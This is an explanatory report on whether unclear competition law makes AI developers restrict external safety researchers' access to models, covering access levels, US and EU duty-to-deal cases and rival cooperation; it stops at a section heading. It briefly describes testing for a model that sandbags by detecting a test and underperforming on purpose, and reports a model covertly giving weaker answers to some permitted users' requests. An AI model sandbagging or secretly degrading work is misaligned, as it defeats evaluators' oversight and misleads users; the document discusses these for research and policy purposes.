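# Does legal uncertainty lead AI developers to withhold model access from external safety researchers?

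## What access do safety researchers get, and how could law chill it?

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They keep their strongest models on their own computers and decide who may use them, who may examine their internal workings, and on what terms. External safety researchers, the people and organizations outside the company who study a model's risks, therefore need the developer's consent for much of their work.

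The law may make developers slower to give that consent. Competition law, which restrains monopolies and agreements between rivals, occasionally obliges a company to supply or work with another against its will, but it is unclear how far that obligation extends. A developer that fears the obligation without knowing its extent might give fewer researchers access, or give them less of it. No published study appears to measure this effect on developers directly, so the case for it rests on legal reasoning and on what companies have said and done.

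### Why outsiders test models, and what they need

Developers test their own models before release. They also invite outsiders to test them, partly because a company checking its own work tends to confirm what it already believes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives this danger as one reason for outside assessment. Developers also want others to believe their safety claims, but some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors if it became public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluators, who see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as a way around this problem.

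How much access safety researchers need depends on the question they are studying. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, accepted that researchers can do some evaluations without the company's help. It said comprehensive evaluations will sometimes require documentation, data, code and the model itself, and perhaps an account of how the company makes its decisions. Commenters named the lack of such access as one of the chief barriers to holding AI companies accountable.

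*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful vocabulary for degrees of access. It was written because the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper distinguishes what evaluators can do to the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have, then combines these into three levels of access.

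| Level | What evaluators can do to the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query it before release, including versions without safety training; read its written reasoning; switch safety filters off | System prompt, topics excluded from training, a list of safeguards, statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train it further on their own data; see the probability it gives to each piece of output | Also tool configurations and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
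| AL3, "white-box" | Also read and alter its internal states; train it towards a goal they define | Also full internal test reports, details of the training data and the thresholds of safety filters | More than 20 business days |

The access levels differ most clearly in the tests they allow. An evaluator may want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If she can use only the public product, she learns little from a refusal, because the model may be unable to answer or may just be trained not to. At AL1, she can put the same questions to a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, and read the model's reasoning. She can do this before release, while the results can still affect the decision to release.

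Even then, her result depends on how well she words her questions. An evaluator with only AL1 access can only reword her prompts, while AL2 access lets her fine-tune the model (train it further on examples she chooses) to see whether this brings out a harmful ability that no prompt did.

Suppose, finally, that the model is sandbagging: it has detected a test and is underperforming on purpose, so its answers look like those of a weaker model. At AL3, a researcher can examine its activations, the numbers passing through the network as it computes, and train a probe, a small detector, to look for signs of hidden ability. The line between AL2 and AL3 is slightly unclear here, because Charnock and colleagues count a limited view of activations as grey-box access in their general scheme but leave it off the list for AL2.

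In January 2026, outside evaluators typically had access near the bottom of this scale. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell from public documents, none had yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. Outside evaluators of two Claude models released in 2025 had about a week, compared with the Code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues judge that developers can clearly provide AL2, but they acknowledge that deeper access has drawbacks. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and supervising visitors takes staff time. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to limit access, regardless of what their lawyers think about duties to share.

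### Four routes to a model

The simplest form of access is the public interface, either the ordinary product or the paid API that software developers use. Anyone with an account can test a model there, though safety filters hide its full capabilities and usage limits may keep the number of trials too small for firm statistics. The developer writes the terms of use, judges whether a user has broken them and can close the account. Large customers can lose access too. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of terms in August 2025, the same month the two companies published safety tests of each other's models.

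Some developers also run programmes for researchers, who apply with a project and, if the developer approves it, typically get free or cheaper use of a model. The model is usually already on sale, so these programmes tend to reduce the cost of testing more than they expand what researchers can access. Access lasts until the credits or the agreed term run out.

Outside groups invited to test a model before release get more access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let several groups read its reasoning. Sometimes OpenAI runs the tests itself and asks outsiders to review them. To find out how dangerous its openly downloadable gpt-oss models could become if misused, it did the malicious fine-tuning itself and asked outsiders to criticise the method, reasoning that few organisations other than the large developers could run such an experiment.

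These external evaluators sign confidentiality agreements. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential and require written approval before an evaluator publishes. One excerpt lifts the restriction for non-commercial research based on the publicly available version. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy and that payment never depends on the result. The developer still chooses which evaluators to invite and need not invite them again.

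In a variant of this route, one evaluator assesses several developers. The nonprofit METR, which assesses the risks of advanced models, got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a four-week window for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR added that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

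Embedded evaluation is the newest arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe a model during training and question the staff who build it. According to the same announcement, no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Some of this work reaches parts of a model that earlier evaluators did not. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, which probably requires something close to white-box access.

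The developer keeps the main decisions here too. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which worries experts quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the visiting team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Access can also have a fixed end date. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months inside OpenAI for its team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

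Legal worries could probably affect some of these routes more than others. No one drafts a contract when a student opens an account, but an embedded team negotiates over documents, staff interviews and publication. The company's lawyers can narrow each of these without anyone outside noticing.

### Chilled researchers and chilled developers

Legal uncertainty means that someone who wants to obey the law cannot work out beforehand what it requires. This is different from strictness. A statute ordering developers to admit every accredited evaluator for 20 business days would be demanding but quite certain, whereas a duty to give "appropriate" access may demand less and still leave a company unsure what it must provide.

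A chilling effect occurs when people or companies avoid lawful, useful conduct because they fear legal consequences. Avoiding unlawful conduct for the same reason is ordinary deterrence. The fear must also change the decision, so a company that would have refused a researcher anyway does not count as chilled, even if it also feared legal consequences.

One common remedy is a safe harbour, a rule or promise that conduct meeting stated conditions will not lead to liability or retaliation. The term is often used more narrowly. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* defines it as a legal provision protecting companies from liability or penalties. The wider sense also includes a developer's own promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts. An antitrust exemption is stronger, and is a statute that exempts defined conduct from American competition law. Government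 agencies cannot create one by issuing guidance, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns companies against confusing the two. Guidance describes how officials intend to enforce the law, but a private party may still sue.

Most discussion of chilling in AI safety concerns researchers. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney, according to Mezha's *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*, which cites the Washington Post. They wrote that independent testers feared losing their accounts or being sued if they probed a model without permission, and they asked the companies for a legal and technical safe harbour. The small literature on these concerns includes a 2020 paper on the legal risks of attacking machine-learning systems for research, another on whether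 getting a model to ignore its safety directions breaks the main American anti-hacking statute, and the 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues for a safe harbour, all cited in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

A developer that gives one researcher access may worry that the next applicant, perhaps one with ties to a competitor, will demand the same. If the developer refuses, the applicant might complain of being shut out from access they need to do their work. If it ends an existing arrangement, the researcher can cite months of trouble-free access as proof that nothing prevented the developer from providing it. A developer that takes this legal risk seriously may be deterred from granting access, whether or not courts would accept such arguments.

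Researchers' fear of being sued and developers' fear of legal liability are easy to confuse because both can leave a model untested, but evidence of one is only weak evidence of the other. If a researcher testifies that she dropped a project for fear of a lawsuit, we don't learn why the developer wrote its terms as it did. The remedies also differ. A developer that promises not to sue researchers removes their main worry but doesn't reduce its own exposure to competition law, and if anything it gives up a means of defending itself.

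The dispute about cooperation between developers adds to the confusion. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* quotes a public statement by Anthropic that clearer antitrust rules would help settle whether and how AI companies can work together on safety standards. Anthropic is treating unclear competition law as an obstacle to working with its rivals, where antitrust scrutiny has always been strictest. The statement does not mention university laboratories or nonprofit evaluators asking to inspect a model.

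### The claim as a chain

Put in full, the claim that legal uncertainty reduces researchers' access has four links:

1. The developer's legal duty to share its model is unclear.
2. The developer sees a legal risk in that unclarity.
3. The risk changes its decision about access.
4. Researchers end up with less access than they would have under clear law.

Suppose a university group asks to fine-tune an unreleased model for four weeks. The developer's security team has no objection, but its lawyers cannot tell whether agreeing would strengthen the next group's claim to access. The company therefore offers black-box queries (AL1) instead of fine-tuning (AL2). It would have agreed to the fine-tuning if a statute had made clear that giving one researcher access creates no duty to another.

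Any step in the argument that legal uncertainty reduces access could be wrong. The law may be clearer than commentators suppose, at least for a researcher who does not compete with the developer. The people who decide about access may never ask a competition lawyer, in which case uncertainty about the duty would not affect their decision. Or the lawyers may warn against a request that the security team has already refused for fear of leaks. From outside, that last case looks just like a chilling effect, because the researchers receive the same refusal and the developer may even have a memo about legal risk on file.

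In the fourth link's comparison, "clear law" could mean a clear duty to give access or a clear freedom to refuse it. A developer that knows it is free to refuse might grant access, because granting one request would no longer commit it to granting others. It might equally refuse, because it would no longer have any reason to worry about doing so. Uncertainty can also help researchers, because a company that suspects it may have a duty to give access might let them in to avoid being the one that tests the question in court.

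## Must a developer give anyone access to its model?

Competition law in the United States and the European Union almost never obliges a developer to let a safety researcher examine its model. The duty to deal protects competition, so normally only a competitor can invoke it, and a university group or nonprofit evaluator usually isn't one. For most researchers, then, there is little doubt about whether the developer owes them access. The law is less clear for evaluators who sell something the developer also sells, and for people in Europe who ask to use a system that the developer has already opened to others.

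These rules apply when one company decides alone. Courts are much stricter when several companies agree not to deal with someone. A contract or statute can also require a developer to give access, even if competition law does not.

### The American freedom to refuse

Anyone who sues a company under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on monopolies, must show that the company has monopoly power in a particular market and gained or kept it through anticompetitive conduct rather than a better product, skill or luck. Refusing to supply a rival doesn't usually count as such conduct. According to Hovenkamp's *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech*, companies are free to choose whom they do business with unless they are dominant and use a refusal to stop rivals from competing effectively.

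The leading case in which a rival won is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The larger company demanded a bigger share of the proceeds and ended the arrangement when the smaller one refused. It then declined to sell the smaller company its lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company. The joint ticket had presumably been profitable, so ending it suggested that the larger company was giving up short-term profit to weaken its rival.

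In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to take this reasoning much further, placing *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. A telecommunications statute required Verizon, the local telephone monopolist in New York, to share its network with competitors, and the plaintiff alleged that it had not done so properly. The Court held that breaking the statute was not in itself an antitrust violation. Verizon had no history of voluntarily dealing with its rivals, so its reluctance to share did not show that it was sacrificing profit. The Court also warned that forced sharing may discourage investment, that judges are poorly placed to set prices and terms, and that rivals who have to negotiate with each other may collude.

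Some lower courts have since set very demanding tests. In *New York v. Facebook* (2021), a federal trial court said a monopolist's refusal to deal is illegal only if the monopolist has dealt with the rival before and still deals with others in the market. The refusal must also cost the monopolist short-term profit and have no conceivable reason except driving the rival out in the long run. Hovenkamp wrote in 2022 that no plaintiff had won a refusal-to-deal case since *Trinko*.

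Michael Kades, then a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought such courts had misread the Supreme Court. In a speech published as *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks* (2023), he pointed to *Otter Tail* (1973). An electricity company had refused to sell or transmit wholesale power to towns that wanted to supply their own residents, although it provided both services to other customers. The Supreme Court condemned the refusal without relying on whether the company had dealt with those towns before. Kades thought the question was whether a company refused in order to create or keep a monopoly, which many kinds of evidence can help answer. The department has since archived the speech, so it is a poor guide to what enforcers think today.

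There may be a second exception, for "essential facilities", meaning inputs that a company must have in order to compete. The Supreme Court has neither accepted nor rejected this doctrine. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, does accept it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, which is within that court's territory. A competitor who relies on the doctrine there must show that:

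1. the company is a monopolist and controls an essential facility, which the competitor cannot get elsewhere;
2. the competitor cannot reasonably or practically duplicate the facility;
3. the company has refused access to it;
4. the company could feasibly provide access.

### AliveCor v. Apple

In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied these rules to AliveCor, which had built a health product on data from the Apple Watch. Its SmartRhythm software, released in 2017, used the watch's heart-rate data to check for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke. When it found a likely episode, it prompted the wearer to take an electrocardiogram. The heart-rate data came from an algorithm that Apple used to track exercise.

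In September 2018, Apple introduced a more accurate exercise algorithm and gave app makers its data instead of the old algorithm's. AliveCor's SmartRhythm could no longer detect episodes reliably, and the company withdrew it in 2019. Apple launched its own alert for irregular heart rhythms around the time of the change.

Apple won without a trial, even though AliveCor had some evidence that looked bad for the company. The old algorithm kept running on the watch for a few years after the change, and people inside Apple had recognised that altering it could harm competitors' features. On appeal, Apple did not dispute that it had monopoly power over heart-rhythm apps on its own watch.

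In *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.*, Judge Friedland (2026) wrote for the court that AliveCor was complaining about a refusal to deal, because Apple had stopped giving competitors data they used in their products. AliveCor therefore needed an exception to the general rule that allows such refusals. It did not argue that *Aspen Skiing* applied, and its essential-facilities argument failed because Apple's own alert used a different set of readings, which Apple also shared with app makers. AliveCor objected that those readings supported only a worse product than Apple's. The court answered that the doctrine does not entitle a competitor to the input that would let it compete most effectively.

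This reasoning would hurt an evaluator who has an ordinary API account and sues for white-box access, because wanting a better test would not be enough. But Apple's alert worked without the disputed data, whereas a developer's own safety staff can read the model's internal states, and that difference might help the evaluator. If the developer sold a testing product that depended on those states, a competing evaluator would have a better argument than AliveCor had.

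Commentators disagree about how the court treated the exceptions. A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit affirms defeat of heart rate data monopolization claims* treats essential facilities as one of them. Wong-Ervin, Sandford and colleagues, in *Antitrust Antidote*, also think the court seemed to recognise two exceptions, but they find the second "troubling". They point out that other courts have recognised only one exception and have applied it only where an earlier, profitable relationship had ended.

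Both camps can cite the opinion, because Friedland calls *Aspen Skiing* the only exception the Supreme Court has recognised but also explains that the Ninth Circuit has separately accepted the essential facilities doctrine. AliveCor lost under that doctrine too, so rejecting the doctrine would not have changed the outcome.

Hovenkamp considers the differences between the two tests largely unimportant, but they could matter to someone who has never had access to the developer's model. *Aspen Skiing* requires an earlier relationship with the developer, so that person could rely only on the essential facilities doctrine.

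### Europe and platforms already open to others

European law also starts from a freedom to refuse, but it gives outsiders more to work with. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty on how the Union functions forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. The classic case on refusals is *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted a much larger competitor, Mediaprint, to deliver its paper through Mediaprint's home-delivery network in return for payment. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, said that a refusal would be abusive only if it met three conditions:

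- it was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access;
- the dominant company had no objective justification for it;
- the service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

Indispensability is the hardest of these to prove. The small publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks instead of its rival's delivery network. It would also have had to show that a second network would be unviable even for a newspaper about as large as its rival's, not just for one with its own low circulation.

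In February 2025, the Court limited the reach of that test in its *Android Auto* judgment (case C-233/23). Android Auto is Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. In 2018, Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, asked Google to make the system work with JuicePass, an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. Google first replied that the system could run only media and messaging apps from outside developers. It later cited security and the resources needed to build a new template, the standard format through which apps of a given type run on the system. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €100 million, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice how the law applied.

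The Court held that the *Bronner* indispensability requirement does not apply when a dominant company developed its platform for third parties to use, and not solely for its own business. Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse even if the outside app could survive without it, provided the platform would make the app more attractive to consumers. The authority must still show that the refusal could harm competition, but the fact that JuicePass stayed on the market and grew did not prove that Google's refusal was harmless.

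Google could justify refusing to build the template if doing so was technically impossible or would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise, it had to build the template within a reasonable time, and could ask for fair and proportionate payment where appropriate.

A paid API fits the Court's description of an open platform fairly well, because a developer builds it for outsiders to use. It's much less clear that the description fits unreleased models, versions without safety training or a model's activations. Developers keep these for their own work and show them to a few invited testers. The Court did not decide whether inviting some testers makes that material a platform. This seems to be the largest uncertainty for a developer that does business in Europe.

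### How much market power do developers have?

These duties apply only to companies with great market power. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. Two years earlier, OpenAI had held half the market.

An American monopolisation claim would be hard to win on these figures. The Ninth Circuit said in *Image Technical Services v. Kodak* (1997) that courts generally look for a market share of about 65%. The share needed for a claim of *attempted* monopolisation is more flexible. Wong-Ervin and colleagues report that another federal appeals court said in February 2026 that it knew of no authority setting a minimum share for such claims.

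Europe's threshold is lower. The Court of Justice normally treats a 50% share as evidence of dominance, and in *United Brands* (1978) it found a banana supplier dominant with a share of 40% to 45%. But that company was several times larger than its nearest competitor, and the Menlo figures don't show Anthropic with such a lead. The rapid changes in the lead also suggest that no developer's power is secure. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies could still do lasting damage in a field where small head starts grow over time.

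A plaintiff could instead argue for a narrower market, as AliveCor did with apps for a single brand of watch. An evaluator has an unusually good reason to try this, because she can't find out whether Claude is safe by testing Gemini. But courts are wary of treating one company's product as a whole market. Even if a court accepted her definition, she would have established only the first element of her case and would still have to show harm to competition.

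### Four requests for access

Suppose that a developer does have enough market power, and that four outsiders ask to examine its newest model.

In the United States, a nonprofit evaluator that the developer has never given access can't rely on *Aspen Skiing*, because it has no earlier dealings with the developer, or on the essential facilities doctrine, because it doesn't compete with the developer. Kades argued that the special rules on refusals to deal do not apply at all when a company turns away a customer rather than a competitor. On that view, *Trinko* would not block the evaluator's claim, but the evaluator would still have to meet the ordinary requirements of Section 2 of the Sherman Act, under which it must show that the refusal helped the developer gain or keep a monopoly.

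The public may well lose a useful check on the model, but antitrust law does not address that kind of harm. Even businesses that lose an ingredient for their own products can fail to show harm to competition. Wong-Ervin and colleagues describe a New York case in which the makers of David protein bars bought the only producer of a plant-based fat substitute, and the producer stopped supplying three other food companies. The court dismissed the companies' claims in February 2026 because they had not identified harm to competition in a properly defined market.

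The evaluator could argue that the developer is avoiding scrutiny to keep customers who would otherwise choose a safer rival. This is an argument about misleading customers, and the safer rival or a consumer-protection agency would be better placed to make it.

European law leads to the same result. JuicePass competed with Google's map apps for drivers looking for charging points, and the newspaper in *Bronner* competed with Mediaprint's. The nonprofit doesn't compete with the developer, so the developer probably wouldn't need to prove that security concerns justified its refusal, although the risk of leaks from an unreleased model would often justify it.

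Cutting off an evaluator that the developer had already admitted looks more like *Aspen Skiing*, since the developer entered the relationship voluntarily and then ended it. But the ski company gave up revenue to hurt a rival. A developer that gives an evaluator free access and staff time, or pays for its work, saves money by stopping. Closing a paying researcher's API account costs the developer some revenue, but the researcher isn't a rival.

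European law is less favorable to developers. In *United Brands*, the Court of Justice held that a dominant supplier could not stop supplying a long-standing customer who followed normal commercial practice and placed ordinary orders. A researcher who had paid for API access for years could at least cite that rule. But the customer in that case was a distributor, so cutting off its supply could affect competition in the banana trade. A researcher would have trouble showing a similar effect.

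An evaluator that sells its services might also complain if the developer dropped it and kept a competing evaluator. Article 102 forbids a dominant company to treat trading partners differently in equivalent dealings when this puts one at a competitive disadvantage to another. In *MEO* (2018), though, the Court observed that a dominant company normally has no interest in excluding a customer from a market where the company itself doesn't compete.

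A developer's reason for ending access would matter in either system. It can point to a leak, a breach of contract, or the end of an agreed term, as with OpenAI's fixed-length pilots. Ending access because the evaluator had published an embarrassing result would be a bad reason, but it wouldn't be an attempt to exclude a competitor.

**An evaluator that also sells a competing product.** If a company that tests models for dangerous behaviour also sells software for monitoring them, and the developer does too, the two are rivals and the doctrine could apply. Hovenkamp would call the developer's decision a "secondary" refusal. His example is a company with the only satellite internet service in a rural area, which also offers phone calls over the internet and blocks rival calling services. Requiring it to carry those services would leave its satellite monopoly intact and only stop it from extending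 that monopoly to phone calls. He thinks courts should examine such refusals much as they examine tying, where a company sells one product only to buyers who also take another. American courts instead apply the same test to all refusals, and that test is nearly impossible to meet.

The monitoring company would therefore probably lose in the United States, unless it had an earlier, profitable arrangement with the developer or could show that no such product can work without the access the company wants. In Europe, it would have a credible case if that access resembled what the developer already offers outsiders, because it might not have to prove that the access was indispensable.

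The main dispute would then be about security. Under *Android Auto*, security can justify refusing access if granting it would itself compromise the platform. A developer could argue that reading activations exposes valuable information about the model, but this would be harder to defend if another outside firm was already reading them on the developer's premises under supervision.

If a dominant developer admits an evaluator only on the condition that it stops working for other laboratories, Kades would not regard this as a refusal to deal. He compares such conditions to *Lorain Journal* (1951), in which a newspaper with a local monopoly broke the law by refusing advertisers who also used rival radio stations. A dominant developer may therefore run a greater legal risk by admitting an evaluator on exclusive terms than by turning it away.

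**A rival laboratory** clearly competes with the developer, but the case for forced sharing is weakest here. The laboratory wants to use the developer's model to compete with that same model, and Hovenkamp calls refusing such a request a "primary" refusal. A company might never build an expensive product if it expected to have to share it with direct competitors.

The facts can still come close to those of *Aspen Skiing*. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, ending an arrangement with a direct rival while continuing to serve other customers. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Anthropic said that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools to compare the two companies' models in coding, writing and safety.

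OpenAI would nonetheless have had a weak claim. Anthropic had a plausible reason to stop a competitor from using Claude to improve a rival product, and OpenAI could compete without Claude. A small laboratory that needed the API to stay in business could show more harm, and *Android Auto* might help it in Europe. But the laboratory would first have to prove that the developer was dominant, and the developer would reply that it was preventing others from copying its model.

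### App developers have more to complain about

The duty to deal matters more for companies that build products on a developer's model. These companies pay for access, can lose their business without it, and increasingly compete with the developer.

Windsurf, a startup that makes an AI coding tool, is the best-known example. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the press reported in early May 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to several Claude models. A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritizing lasting partnerships because its capacity was limited. Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic was also promoting Claude Code, which competed directly with Windsurf. OpenAI's purchase never closed,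 and another company eventually bought most of Windsurf.

Anthropic's terms bar customers from using its models to build a competing product or service. Brookings argues that this ban could cover coding, legal or financial apps that compete with Anthropic's own, as well as rival models. Google and OpenAI also prohibit customers from using their services or outputs to develop competing models.

A company like Windsurf can therefore show nearly everything that a nonprofit evaluator can't, including rivalry, lost revenue and an effect on a market with paying customers. But its ability to switch suppliers weakens its case. Windsurf now offers users more than 20 models, and Brookings notes that a coding app cut off by one developer can turn to another's equally capable model, or to cheap Chinese models that anyone can download. Brookings concludes that American antitrust law currently offers such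 companies little help. Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to require developers to treat similar customers alike, partly because antitrust suits are slow and would have to target one developer at a time.

An evaluator who wants to test a particular model can't substitute another, so she has a stronger claim that the model is irreplaceable. Her claim that the refusal harms competition is much weaker.

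### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, many AI researchers accused Anthropic of using its control over a model against potential competitors. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 and disclosed a new restriction in the system card, a document about the model's safety (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic would make Claude less effective when users asked for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips.

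Users would not know this was happening. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model would still answer, but less well. The limits on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, visibly sent users to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the covert restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic objected too. The day after the release, the company apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, but it did not remove the restriction, as a second post by Willison (2026) points out.

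No lawsuit or agency action over these limits appears to have followed, though several cases from the next few months are easy to mistake for one:

- The legal-technology startup Legion sued after losing access to Fable 5. As Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, reported, its target was a Commerce Department order that barred foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic was not a defendant.
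- A subscriber filed a proposed class action in California over usage limits and worse service, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service*.
- CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* covers an antitrust suit filed in September, which concerns an alleged agreement among four companies to slow AI development.

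The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces both competition and consumer-protection law, also has an open inquiry. Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic disclosed the inquiry in its share-offering documents. In October, CBS News described it as an inquiry into possible consumer-protection violations.

Consumer protection law would probably also have been the better basis for a complaint about Fable 5. An antitrust claim by a researcher who builds competing models would have faced the same problems as one by a rival laboratory, including Anthropic's market share and the availability of other models. A customer who paid for Fable 5 and unknowingly received weakened answers could have claimed that she was misled, and she would not have had to prove a monopoly. But Anthropic made the restriction visible so quickly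 that few customers had a loss worth suing over.

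## May rival developers share models and safety findings?

Some of the people best equipped to test an AI model work for its developer's competitors. American law generally allows them to test it, and allows rival developers to warn each other about security flaws, as long as each company makes its own decisions about prices, products and release dates. An agreement between rivals to slow development is much riskier, and could be illegal no matter how good the reason. The law is least certain where safety work depends on facts that competitors normally keep from each other, such as what an unreleased model can do and when it will be released.

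An independent evaluator who signs a separate contract with each developer avoids most of these legal risks, though not all of them.

### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It can apply to companies that are far from having a monopoly, but only if they have made an agreement. It therefore doesn't apply to a developer that delays a model because its own tests went badly, but it does apply if the developer delays because a rival has promised to do the same.

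Courts condemn some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", without examining their effects. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and limiting output as agreements of this kind. In the classic case, *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price. They pointed out that federal officials had known about the scheme, but the Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

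For most other agreements, courts use the "rule of reason". They consider the agreement's terms, purpose and effect on the market, then weigh its harm to competition against its benefits. Defendants often win under this test but rarely under the per se rule, so much of the litigation is about which one applies. Losing is expensive because private plaintiffs can recover three times their damages.

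Safety is hard to use as a defence under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price for new work because, it argued, cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. Developers would do better to argue that working together gives customers a more reliable product, which is a benefit antitrust law recognises.

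Courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information. Telling a rival about next year's prices can help both companies raise them without any explicit promise. Sharing a software bug probably wouldn't have that effect. Courts may treat a joint refusal to deal, in which companies agree not to do business with someone, as illegal per se or judge it under the rule of reason, depending on who agreed and how much market power they have.

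Article 101 of the EU treaty similarly forbids agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that bring improvements if consumers share the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation automatically clears many joint research agreements, but companies that already compete qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The largest developers might therefore have to justify their cooperation case by case.

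### Testing each other's models and sharing flaws

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested several GPT and reasoning models. A court would very probably judge an exercise like this under the rule of reason and find it lawful. The tests didn't restrict what either company could sell, and each company learned about faults its own staff might have missed.

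The companies tested only models that were already on sale. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have feared that testing unreleased models would draw more attention from regulators. That is possible, but he offers no evidence, and there is an obvious commercial explanation. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a rival that tests it learns what it will be competing against.

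The same knowledge makes testing before release harder to defend in court. Suppose OpenAI's testers learn that the next Claude model is much better at coding and will come out in March. OpenAI could use this to time its own release or decide where to invest. Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce the risk by keeping the testers away from product staff and reporting only safety results, but no American court has ruled on such an arrangement.

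Developers have a clearer legal basis for sharing vulnerabilities. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that properly designed exchanges of information on cyberattacks between companies were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. According to Mondaq's summary, the statement covered technical material such as the signatures of known threats and ways to defend against them, as opposed to prices, costs, output, customers or business plans.

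Much AI safety information fits that description, including reports of incidents, methods of misuse and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A developer could tell a rival that a particular prompt gets past its filters and suggest that the rival check its own. The developer's legal position would be weaker if it added that it was holding its model back until the flaw was fixed and asked the rival to do the same, because that would invite an agreement about when to release a product.

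Antitrust enforcers have watched this kind of cooperation without condemning it. In April 2026, the press reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were cooperating to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to discuss the case. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he said the division monitored such matters and was open to new approaches, but would still pursue unlawful collaboration.

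### Was Project Glasswing a joint refusal to deal?

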